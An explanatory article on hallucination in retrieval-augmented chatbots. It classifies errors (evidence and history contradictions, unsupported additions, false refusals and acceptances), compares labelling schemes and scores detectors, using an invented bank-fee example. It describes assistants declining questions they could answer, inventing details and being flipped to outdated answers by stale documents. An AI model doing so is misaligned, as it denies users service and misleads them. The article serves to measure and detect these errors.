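# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented dialogue systems: classifying, detecting and measuring misused evidence, contradicted history and user-reported errors

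## How a retrieval-augmented assistant answers, and what its replies can be checked against

A retrieval-augmented dialogue system is a chatbot that searches a collection of documents when a user writes to it and bases its reply on the results. Companies run such assistants over their own help pages, price lists and policies. Without retrieval, a language model relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date and won't include last month's fee schedule. The documents help fill these gaps, but the model can still misread a passage, add to it, or lose track of what the user said earlier in a long conversation. The usual word for such errors is "hallucination", although researchers disagree about how broadly it applies.

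Retrieval was used in question answering before it was applied to conversation. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) gave BART-Large, a language model of the time, a search over Wikipedia and had researchers from their lab mark whether any part of a reply was factually wrong. Retrieval reduced the share of replies with factual errors from 68.2% to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. The best design did worse with more text, with its share rising from 7.9% with five documents to 19.8% with twenty-five. These percentages are now dated, but there is still reason to expect some errors. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, even after a perfect search, a model can misinterpret the passages or mishandle a conflict between a passage and what it learned in training.

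### One turn, step by step

In an invented conversation, a customer tells a bank's assistant that they opened their account four months ago and may move to another bank. The assistant offers to help. The customer asks, "What does closing it cost?" According to a passage in the bank's documents, closing an account within six months of opening it carries a $40 fee, and after six months there is no fee.

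The question makes a poor search query because "it" could refer to anything. So a language model first uses the earlier turns to rewrite the question as a standalone query, such as "fee for closing a bank account opened four months ago". *CompCQR* (2026), a paper on conversational search, writes this step as M(q, H), where the model M takes the current question q and the history H and returns the standalone query. That query then goes to the search engine.

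Rewriting the user's last message improves the search considerably. In *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 666 multi-turn tasks, the best search engine returned on average 40% of the relevant passages in its top five results when given only the user's last message, and 49% when given a rewritten version. For questions that make no sense without the earlier turns, the figure rose from 39% to 52%. Rewriting is also the earliest point at which a turn can go wrong. If a user wants to close a bank account and the rewriter replaces "it" with "credit card", the search will return pages about credit cards, and the model may then report those pages accurately without answering the user's question.

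The assistant then runs the search. *Scalaris* (2026) describes a fairly typical arrangement for an enterprise assistant, though its store holds facts and entities from user interactions instead of policy pages. It searches by meaning (comparing numerical representations of texts), by exact words, and by following links in a graph. It then merges the ranked lists by each result's position, so the scores needn't be comparable, and passes the best results to the answering model. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches small chunks but gives the model text assembled from the larger sections that contain them. Anyone checking replies from such a system needs the larger text, since a claim that seems invented when compared with the small chunk may come from the next paragraph.

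Bank documents seem to be hard to search. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the top five search results contained 32% of the relevant passages for their banking pages, compared with an average of 52% for the four domains taken from an earlier benchmark. They point to the length of the documents and to near-identical pages from several companies about checking accounts and credit cards. We should therefore expect searches to sometimes return a plausible passage about the wrong product.

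Finally the model writes the reply. The prompt in *MTRAG-UN* asks for fewer than 150 words "grounded in the provided documents", and for an admission when the documents contain no answer. (Models break that second instruction in both directions: they answer without the material, which is false acceptance, or decline with the answer in front of them, which is false refusal.)

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, a benchmark for detecting hallucination in Korean financial conversations, give a compact notation for all this. At turn n:

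- H_n = ((q_1, a_1), …, (q_(n−1), a_(n−1))) is the conversation history, every earlier question with its reply;
- q_n is the current question;
- P_n is the set of retrieved passages;
- a_n = f(H_n, q_n, P_n) is the reply, where f is the model.

For the bank customer, n is 2. H_2 holds the remark about the four months and the assistant's offer of help, q_2 is the question about cost, P_2 includes the passage on fees, and a_2 should be "$40". Cho and colleagues replace the passages at each turn, so the text that supported a_1 may be gone when the model writes a_2. A statement carried over from a_1 can then look unsupported even though the earlier passages supported it. Logs should therefore include the passages from every turn.

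### Faithful and true

A reply usually contains several claims, which are statements small enough to mark individually as supported or not supported. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. The bank's documents don't contain the sentence "closing your account today costs $40", but the passage and the customer's remark together entail it. They also entail that the customer can avoid the fee by waiting a little over two months.

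Faithfulness means that the material given to the model supports the reply, while factuality means that the reply is true of the world. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, call faithfulness a "more limited goal" than truthfulness, since it means sticking to documents "that we implicitly trust". A trusted document can be out of date. Suppose the bank abolished the closing fee last week and nobody updated the search index. The assistant retrieves the old page and answers "$40", which is faithful but false. Comparing the reply with P_2 and H_2 won't reveal the error. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes, following earlier work, factuality needs an outside source of truth.

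One of Shuster and colleagues' models wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was the manager of Monaco. They highlighted the statement as false, but noted that Henry did hold the job at the time of their Wikipedia copy. Conversely, an answer can be correct but unfaithful to its context. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year.

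Outdated passages can turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the right answer had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then added a document supporting the superseded answer. With no instruction to trust the document, the answer flipped in 30% of cases for Llama and 37% for Qwen, two families of open models. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had right. Putting dates in the prompt changed little, but when the prompt stated when the old evidence stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases.

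In a field test of a deployed financial assistant, Cho and colleagues count outdated reference documents as errors but keep them separate from hallucinations. That seems right, because whoever maintains the documents has to fix these errors, and a better detector of unfaithful replies would not find them.

Some papers use these terms differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls both failures "hallucination" and distinguishes factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. Older papers use the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Some newer work has redefined "extrinsic", which in *The Map of Misbelief*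 means not grounded in the model's training data.

Liu and colleagues sensibly conclude that a label means little until somebody states what the reply was compared with. They imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, asked where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarization would call this a hallucination, but a researcher on general question answering would not. They propose writing down, before labelling anything, what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. The labeller in the bank example could easily need a rule for conflicts. If the search also returned an account record with an opening date eight months back, the record would contradict the customer's "four months".

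Hallucination rates are not comparable between studies that define hallucination differently. Liu and colleagues mark each claim true, false or unknown, and count a reply as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. Rashkin and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting any information that is neither stated in the documents nor inferable from them. If the bank's assistant adds that closing takes five working days, and the passage contains nothing about timing, the addition is a hallucination under the stricter rule but only an unknown claim under the other. Either rule is defensible, but the stricter one looks better for a bank because customers may plan around the five days.

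### Passages, history and the user's report

Suppose the assistant tells the customer that closing is free because the account is more than six months old. This agrees with the passage, which says there is no fee after six months, but it contradicts the conversation history, where the customer wrote "four months". If the assistant had quoted a fee of $60, the passage would have been enough to catch the error.

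A reply can thus be checked separately against the passages and the history to show which of them it conflicts with. The literature often merges the two. Ji and colleagues treat both dialogue history and external knowledge as the "source", and Cho and colleagues use one label for a conflict with either. Merging them is harmless as long as the checker receives both, but a checker that receives only P_n will approve the free closure.

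The customer writes back, "No, I told you I opened it four months ago." This is a user report, a term that also covers a thumbs-down, a complaint or a bad review. It is the third reference point, but unlike the other two, it records how somebody found the error. The assistant's reply still conflicts with the history, so it is both a history contradiction and a user-reported error. A spreadsheet that allows only one of these labels per reply will undercount the other.

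A user's error report doesn't prove that the reply was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. In that study, a model classified only 47.9% of the critical feedback from real conversations as applying to everyone who asks the same question. But users also notice problems that automatic checks miss. The study tested an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's reply, on cases where a revision written with the user's feedback fixed the problem and one written without it did not. In real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed version only 34% of the time for one revising model and 54% for another. These figures are rough because another model call decided whether each revision fixed the problem, and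 its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

### Scoring a detector

A detector is any program or model that labels a reply as faithful or hallucinated. It can be an LLM judge, or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, such as the one Rashkin and colleagues used. Detectors make mistakes too, and researchers describe those mistakes with three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

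F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 20 of 100 replies are hallucinated and a detector flags 25 replies, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Its F1 score is about 0.67.

Calculating any of the three numbers requires correct labels to compare with. These normally come from people, and people disagree. Ahmed and colleagues used a judge to grade their models' answers. When they tested it on 200 human-labelled responses, it matched the final labels 92.5% of the time. The two human annotators had agreed on only 76% of the responses before an adjudicator settled the rest.

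F1 on its own can mislead. Cho and colleagues tested language models as detectors on 808 samples, exactly half of them hallucinated. Llama-3.1-8B caught 95.8% of the hallucinations (recall), but only 52.0% of its flags were correct (precision), for an F1 of 0.674. Qwen3-32B caught 61.4% of the hallucinations, and 90.5% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.732. A detector that flagged every reply in this test would have an F1 of 0.667, barely below Llama's. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored below that baseline, at 0.655, but it was more useful than Llama because it labelled 72.0% of the replies correctly, against Llama's 53.7%.

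## Assigning each error to a type

An assistant can misquote a fee, forget what the customer wrote, or decline a question that it had the material to answer. These errors need different repairs, so it helps to record which one happened. The labeller needs the retrieved passages as the model received them, the full conversation history, and the reply split into claims. The questions then go in this order:

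1. Do the passages and the history together contain enough information to answer the question?
2. Did the assistant answer or decline? Declining an answerable question is a false refusal, and answering an unanswerable one is a false acceptance. Declining an unanswerable question is correct. In all these cases the labelling can stop, and only an answer to an answerable question goes on to the next step.
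3. Does any claim conflict with the passages (an evidence contradiction) or with the history (a history contradiction)?
4. Does any remaining claim go beyond what the passages and history state or imply? If so, it is an unsupported addition.
5. Does the reply address what the user asked? If not, it is irrelevant, however accurate.

Cho and colleagues also start from answerability. An answer to an unanswerable question consists of unsupported claims, so a labeller who began with the claims would label it an unsupported addition. Contradictions also have to come before unsupported additions. A passage that contradicts a claim fails to support it, so a labeller who asked question 4 first would label every contradiction an unsupported addition.

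In the bank conversation the right answer is $40. Here are five wrong replies to "What does closing it cost?"

| Reply | Type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Closing your account costs $60." | Evidence contradiction | The passage gives $40. |
| "Your account is over six months old, so there is no fee." | History contradiction | The passage does waive the fee after six months, but the customer said four. |
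| "Closing it costs $40 and takes five working days." | Unsupported addition | The passage contains nothing about timing. |
| "I have no information about closing fees." | False refusal | The passage and the customer's remark together give the answer. |
| "Accounts more than six months old are free to close." | Irrelevant reply | This is accurate, but the customer's account is newer. |

The two replies about six-month-old accounts need different labels. "Your account is over six months old" is a false statement about this customer, while "Accounts more than six months old are free to close" makes no statement about this customer. A strict labeller could argue that the second reply implies one and label it a history contradiction, so the written guidelines should settle this in advance.

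"Your account is over six months old, so there is no fee" also contains two claims, but the claim about the fee is wrong only because the claim about the account's age is wrong. Counting both would count one error twice. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for auditing long conversations. The auditor finds the earliest turn with an error, marks later errors that follow from it as "propagation", and quotes only the wrong words. The same rule works for claims within a single reply.

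None of the five replies is a false acceptance, because the question is answerable. If the search had returned only pages about credit cards, the same reply of "$40" would be a false acceptance, even though the figure would still be correct. Cho and colleagues built their false acceptances this way, by keeping a good reply and replacing its passages with similar ones that lacked the answer. Assigning a label therefore requires looking at the reply's inputs as well as the reply.

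### How published schemes divide the errors

Early dialogue benchmarks used few labels. The BEGIN benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), has three: fully attributable, not attributable, and generic (for replies vague enough to fit many conversations). A wrong fee, an invented processing time and an off-topic remark all count as "not attributable". For *FaithDial* (2022), crowd workers rewrote unfaithful replies. They also labelled replies with BEGIN's classes and recorded each reply's function, such as disclosing something about the speaker or acknowledging a remark.

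Newer schemes make finer distinctions, but they label different things. Cho and colleagues assign one type to a whole reply. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking dialogue claim by claim, gives a reason for each claim it cannot verify. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers many writing tasks besides dialogue and marks the wrong words within the output. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the stage that caused them: chunking (cutting documents into pieces), retrieval, reranking (reordering the search results with a second model) or generation.

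| Scheme | Labels | What it separates | What it merges or leaves out | One "contradiction" label for passages and history? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and colleagues | Contradictory (financial-term misunderstanding, number error, modifier change, inconsistency with earlier turns); unverifiable; irrelevance; false refusal; false acceptance | Wrong answers from wrong decisions to answer or decline | Merges opinions with invented details | Yes, but one of the four kinds marks conflicts with earlier turns |
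| Lewis and colleagues | Contradicted; lacking evidence; out-of-scope; abstention | Opinions from unsupported facts | Merges justified and unjustified refusals; no label for irrelevance | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Wrong task type; unmet task requirement; contradiction with input; baseless information; omission; contradiction within output; structural incoherence; factual recall error; factual inference error; fabricated entity; fictional attribution | Unfaithful from untrue content; conflict with the input from self-contradiction | No labels for refusals | Yes, since both are part of the input |
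| Leung and colleagues | Chunking: overchunking, underchunking, context mismatch. Retrieval: missed retrieval, low relevance, semantic drift. Reranking: low recall, low precision. Generation: abstention failure, fabricated content, parametric overreliance, incomplete answer, misinterpretation, contextual misalignment, chronological inconsistency, numerical error | Causes, even when the replies look alike | No generation type for declining with the answer in hand | No history label, because the questions are single-turn |

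None of the four main schemes has separate top-level labels for evidence and history contradictions. Cho and colleagues come closest, but their four kinds of error overlap. Three describe what is wrong with the wording (a financial term, a number, or a qualifier such as "minimum"), while the fourth describes what the reply conflicts with. In their own prompt for creating conflicts with earlier turns, they suggest changing terms, qualifiers or numbers. If the assistant tells the bank customer, "You opened your account eight months ago", the reply contains both a number error and an inconsistency with the history. Separate columns for the source of the conflict and the kind of mistake would avoid this overlap.

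*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) merges more error types. Its "context inconsistency" label covers anything unfaithful to the supplied context, so it would apply to both the $60 fee and the invented five working days.

Cho and colleagues' definition of "unverifiable" also has a gap, because they check contradictions against both the passages and the history, but support against the passages alone. Read literally, the definition makes "you opened your account four months ago" unverifiable, although the customer said so. Question 4 therefore also accepts support from the history. But it shouldn't accept everything in the history, because an assistant that invented the five working days in one turn could then cite itself in the next. Lewis and colleagues avoid this by carrying forward only verified claims and opinions.

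The schemes can also differ on whether a reply is wrong. In one example from Leung and colleagues, a user asks which platform a travel company introduced in April 2019. The chunk given to the model was missing the sentence about an online booking platform, and the model replied that the platform was not specified. Leung and colleagues record an overchunking error, because the answer was in the document collection. Cho and colleagues would call the reply a correct refusal, because the answer was not in the passages given to the model. A team judging the model should count the reply as correct, but a team judging the whole product should count it as an error.

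Labelling causes takes more work, and it is unclear whether the labels lead to better repairs. Leung and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on 832 wrong answers to questions about finance, law and medicine. It attributed roughly 30% each to chunking, retrieval and generation, and only 34 answers to fabricated content. They then split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model, and the number of wrong answers fell to 534. However, an engineer might have tried the same changes without any labels, and the study did not compare the two approaches. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that plans repairs directly from a flawed output, and reports consistent gains across several benchmarks. Automatic repair may therefore not require error types, but anyone who wants to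 know how often an assistant forgets what customers said still needs them.

### How well people agree

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Lewis and colleagues report the most relevant figures for dialogue. They used a language model to split the replies in 140 conversations from BEGIN, FaithDial and two similar benchmarks into claims. Three linguistics undergraduates corrected the list and gave each claim one of five labels (the four reasons in the table, or "verifiable"). Their training consisted of a 15-minute video and an hour of joint practice. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.832, which is high for so little training.

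Two details make the alpha of 0.832 less impressive. It covers only the claims that the students had in common, and on average any two students shared 75% of the claims that either had listed. Contradictions were also very rare, so alpha shows little about how well people agree on them. Of the 888 claims in the final set, 418 were verifiable, 227 out-of-scope, 213 lacking evidence, 22 abstentions and 8 contradicted, even though Lewis and colleagues had deliberately included 20 conversations in which a model had found contradictions.

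The new labels differed from the original benchmarks in 60 of 227 turns, or 26.4%. The students marked 52 of these turns unverifiable although the original annotators had accepted them. Of those 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The original annotators had marked another six turns unverifiable, but these could be verified from earlier turns. The last two contained garbled text. If we don't count opinions and uncertainty as errors, the disagreement falls to 42 turns, or 18.5%. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions and their framing of the task may also have made the students stricter.

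Agreement tends to fall as labels get finer. When reviewers checked the experts' labels in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic question-answering corpus, kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its fine type.

The set-up matters at least as much. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) had verified answers to compare with, and kappa was at least 0.94 for each of 17 models. Those for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) saw each original output beside an altered version, and kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used 400 real dialogues, and agreement on whether a hallucination had occurred at all was only 0.591. A team labelling its own logs is in much the same position, so its agreement will probably start closer to 0.6 than to 0.9.

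Clearer guidelines can raise agreement between annotators. In *PRISM* (2026), a study on recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, annotators initially reached a kappa of 0.532 when labelling hallucinations. After the researchers rewrote the guidelines to distinguish unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases, implied constraints and minor differences in wording, kappa was 0.746 on a second set of examples. The task is different, but people labelling chatbot replies also have to distinguish additions from paraphrases.

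### Opinions, hedges and true facts that the passages lack

Suppose the bank's assistant adds, "Staying with us would be the better choice." Cho and colleagues count unfounded opinions and recommendations as unverifiable, and therefore as hallucinations. Lewis and colleagues treat them as out of scope because no document could confirm them, but still record them in case the assistant later contradicts them.

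The choice has a large effect on error rates. In the students' sample of 888 claims, the rate is 53% (470 claims) if every claim they did not mark verifiable counts as an error, but 25% (221 claims) if only contradicted claims and those lacking evidence count. A sensible rule for a bank would count recommendations that a customer might act on, such as the advice to stay, and ignore pleasantries like "I'm sorry you're thinking of leaving."

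Hedged errors are similarly hard to classify. The bank's assistant might wrongly reply, "I think it's about $60, but please check with a branch." Under the guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026*, a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty is an error but not a hallucination. Lewis and colleagues label expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, but in their examples the assistant says only that it doesn't know something, such as how many dog breeds there are. The bank's assistant also gives a figure, which customers may well remember while forgetting the warning, so it is safer to label the $60 as an evidence contradiction and record the hedge in a separate column. Anyone who wants to count only confident errors can still filter out the hedged ones.

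The assistant might also offer a true fact that the passages lack: "Move your standing orders first, because they stop when the account closes." Under BEGIN, information without support in the evidence is not attributable, whether or not it is true. Xu and colleagues apply their "baseless information" label only to tasks that require strict adherence to the source. Leung and colleagues call content fabricated only if neither the retrieved chunks nor outside evidence supports it. Their "parametric overreliance" covers answers that draw on the model's own knowledge instead of the documents, even if that knowledge is correct.

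For a retrieval-based assistant, the advice about standing orders is best labelled an unsupported addition. If anyone checks whether the advice is true, they should record the result separately. If customers find such advice useful, the bank can add it to the documents, and the next reply that includes it will be faithful.

### How well models name the type

Models are worse at naming an error's type than at detecting the error. Cho and colleagues asked models to choose between "no hallucination" and the five types, then calculated an F1 score for each type and averaged the five. The table compares that average with the F1 score for detecting a hallucination.

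| Model | Detecting an error (F1) | Naming its type (average F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.674 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 0.289 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.732 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5 | 0.823 | 0.717 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.849 | 0.725 |

The columns exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model can score high in the first by flagging every reply but has no similarly easy way to score high in the second. These models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

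The stronger models miss hallucinations more often than they misname them. In the naming test, GPT-5 labelled 73 of the 404 hallucinated replies as fine. It flagged the other 331 and named the type correctly for 283 of them, or 85%. It misnamed the remaining 48, including 20 contradictions and 11 false acceptances that it called unverifiable. The order of the labelling questions is meant to prevent these two confusions.

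Some evidence suggests that working in order helps a model too. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to sort replies into faithful answers, hallucinations, false refusals and correct refusals. Its accuracy was 82.2% when it was trained on labels alone, and 89.6% when the training examples also contained a short explanation that first stated whether the question was answerable and then assessed the reply. The explanations usually also quoted the relevant evidence, so part of the gain may come from learning to find it.

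With more categories, accuracy drops further. On the test set of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a text contained a hallucination 63.1% of the time, but chose the right label from 11 types and "no hallucination" only 40.3% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model that they trained on similar synthetic examples scored 89.1% and 83.1% on the same two tasks. Its F1 was 0.85 for baseless information and 0.71 for contradictions of the input, but only 0.27 for factual inference errors, such as confusing two people or events. Adding paragraphs from Wikipedia raised the F1 for factual inference errors to 0.52. Labels that depend on outside facts are therefore a poor choice for a detector that sees only the conversation and the retrieved passages.

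The cause of an error seems to be the hardest thing to label automatically. When Leung and colleagues reviewed 406 answers that their classifier had marked wrong, they confirmed that 377 were wrong. The classifier's labels matched theirs on the responsible stage in 57.8% of those cases, and its accuracy on the error type was 40.3%. It attributed 122 errors to the generating model, compared with the annotators' 93, and 127 to retrieval, compared with their 161. A team that relied on it could spend time adjusting prompts when retrieval needed fixing.

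Rare types need particular care. In the sample the three students labelled, GPT-5 marked 28 claims as contradicted, but the students agreed with only 6. They had labelled 11 of the others as lacking evidence, 8 as verifiable and 3 as out-of-scope. A person should therefore review the contradictions a model marks before anyone counts them.

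## Checking a reply against the retrieved passages

Most customers have never read their bank's fee schedule, so they are unlikely to notice when an assistant misquotes it. A person or a program has to compare the reply with the retrieved passages to find evidence contradictions and unsupported additions. These labels describe only the finished reply, not how the model went wrong, which is also useful to know.

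The table lists five ways to misuse evidence. The main passage is still the one about closing fees, which are $40 within six months of opening and nothing afterwards.

| Misuse | Example | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicting the passage | "Closing your account costs $60." | Evidence contradiction |
| Adding to it | "Closing takes five working days." | Unsupported addition |
| Ignoring it in favour of what the model learned in training | "Closing costs $25", because many banks in the training data charged $25 | Evidence contradiction |
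| Joining facts from different passages wrongly | A second passage says that savings accounts close within two days, and the assistant promises this to a customer with a checking account | Unsupported addition |
| Citing a passage that doesn't support the claim | "Closing costs $40", with a link to the page on credit cards | None, because the claim is supported and only the citation is wrong |

When a reply gives a wrong fee, the reply alone doesn't show whether the error came from misreading the passage or from the model's training. To find out, someone has to ask the model the same question without the passage and see whether it gives the same figure. Wrongly combined facts are easy to miss because each part of the sentence appears somewhere in the passages.

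Citations need a separate check, which compares the claim with the cited passage alone and then with the others. If only an uncited passage supports the claim, the customer has the right fee but can't verify it. (The HalluHard benchmark includes citation checks for whole conversations.)

### Checking claim by claim

The standard check splits a reply into claims and looks for evidence for each one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, spell out the steps:

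1. Split the reply. A language model turns each sentence into self-contained claims, keeping negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It sees only the reply, so the passages can't influence how it words the claims.
2. Find the evidence. The program cuts the passages into overlapping chunks of a few sentences and compares the claim with every chunk. A cheaper version searches for the best passage and looks only there.
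3. Test for entailment. An LLM judge labels the claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "baseless" (an unsupported addition) against each chunk.
4. Combine the results for each claim. A contradiction in any chunk takes priority. Otherwise one supporting chunk is enough, and a claim with neither is baseless. The judge then rereads the full text and can overturn this first label.
5. Combine the claims. A single contradicted or baseless claim makes the whole reply hallucinated.

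Their worked example concerns a free trial. The context has four sentences:

- A: Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
- B: Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
- C: The trial lasts 14 days.
- D: Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The assistant's reply contains five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
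| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy applies to all users | B | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | B | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | C | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days | A, B and D together | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | None | Baseless |

The usual score is the share of claims that the passages support:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims = 2 / 5 = 0.4

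The claim about the extension shows why the judge rereads the full text in a second pass. The chunks in this example are two sentences long, so none of them contains A, B and D together, and the first pass labels the claim baseless. Without the second pass, the score would be 1/5, or 0.2. A checker that used only the best passage for each claim would make the same mistake. In a dialogue system, the evidence must also include what the user said, so the VISTA method checks claims against earlier turns too.

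Checking claims separately seems to work well. On 408 carefully relabelled replies, Yu and colleagues' method reached an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best of the other detectors they tested. On a larger set of 2,675 replies, the figures were 0.845 and 0.724, but two of the authors relabelled that set themselves, so an independent test would be useful. Most of the gain came from handling claims one at a time, and the second pass helped more on some data than on others. The method also takes a lot of computation. Five claims and three chunks already require fifteen comparisons before the second pass begins.

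An average over claims can hide a serious error. A reply with one wrong fee and nine correct statements about opening hours scores 0.9, and an assistant can raise its score just by repeating more of the passage. The share of replies with at least one unsupported claim is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

### Support and the absence of contradiction

Some tools count only contradictions. Their score is

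1 − contradicted claims / all claims

For the free-trial reply this gives 1 − 2/5, or 0.6, because the invented email support no longer counts against it. The gap between the two scores is the share of unsupported additions. It is largest when the search returns nothing and the reply still makes factual claims. The reply then scores 0 on faithfulness because no passage supports it, and 1 on the second measure because no passage contradicts it.

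This happened in Bal and Puhan (2026), *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked GPT-4o-mini 250 biomedical questions, giving it passages found by five ways of searching a collection of research abstracts, and then repeated the test without passages. They scored the replies with DeepEval, an open-source evaluation tool.

| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
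| --- | --- | --- |
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system without evidence got the highest faithfulness score, 0.978, although its replies mostly failed to address the question. Bal and Puhan call this score an artefact because the model had no evidence to contradict. However, their methods section defines the metric as the share of claims that the context supports, while their explanation of the score treats the metric as the absence of contradictions, which fits the result much better.

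The artefact also casts some doubt on the other scores. Faithfulness hardly differed between the five retrieval methods, even though their scores for retrieving relevant passages ranged from 0.671 to 0.852. Bal and Puhan conclude that a prompt telling the model to use only the documents suppresses hallucination whichever search method supplies them. That may be right, but if unsupported additions don't lower the faithfulness score, it would differ just as little between methods if the model were filling gaps from memory. GPT-4o-mini also judged its own replies, which could have inflated the scores.

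Anyone adopting a faithfulness tool can spend a few minutes running it on some factual replies with the passages deleted. If the scores go up, the tool is counting contradictions. They also need to decide how to score a reply with no claims, such as "I don't have that information". The formula gives 0/0, and a tool that treats this as 1 gives a perfect score to an assistant that declines every question. Leaving such replies out of the average, and counting them separately as correct or false refusals, avoids the problem.

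### Four kinds of detector

Whichever score a team chooses, something has to decide whether the passages support the text. There are four main kinds of detector:

- Entailment models are cheap and need no prompt, but they usually return only a score.
- LLM judges need no training data and can explain their verdicts, but their accuracy depends on the model and the prompt.
- Span detectors learn from human annotations to mark the wrong words in a reply.
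- Activation-based methods look at the numbers that a language model computes internally while it reads the reply, and predict from these whether the reply is faithful.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) compared all four on the same 2,700 replies. Besides F1, they report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated reply higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

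| Detector | Kind | AUROC | F1 | Time per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck | Entailment model | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms (older hardware) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked directly | LLM judge | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms (separate machine) |
| LettuceDetect-large | Span detector | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | Activations | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | Activations | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
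| LettuceDetect-large and the 14B probe, averaged | Both | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

The comparison is unfair to LLM judges. Rathmayr and colleagues used small models and one untuned prompt, and the 3B model almost never labelled a reply unsupported. They describe their judge scores as lower bounds. The span detector and the probes were also trained on other replies from the same collection, while the judges had no training for the task.

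A stronger judge does much better. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with a carefully written prompt. On their new benchmark, TRIVIA+, it reached an F1 of 0.694, against 0.663 for a Mistral-7B model trained as a detector. On an older set of question-answering replies, the trained model scored higher, at 0.671 against 0.617. A team without labelled data can therefore reasonably start with a good LLM judge, and today's models should score higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

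### Models trained to mark wrong spans

The older set is part of RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024. RAGTruth made trained detectors practical. It contains nearly 18,000 replies that six models wrote from supplied material in question answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks. Human annotators marked the unfaithful words. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that they also recorded whether each marked span conflicted with the material or had no basis in it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. In question answering, the share of replies with at least one marked span ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

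*LettuceDetect* (2025) is a typical detector trained on these annotations. The model takes the passages, question and reply as one text and gives each token of the reply (a word or part of a word) a probability of being hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a span. If the bank's assistant writes "Closing costs $40 and takes five working days", a good span detector would highlight only the last part, which saves a reviewer time. But it wouldn't show which passage it had used, and Yu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a check that returns the evidence.

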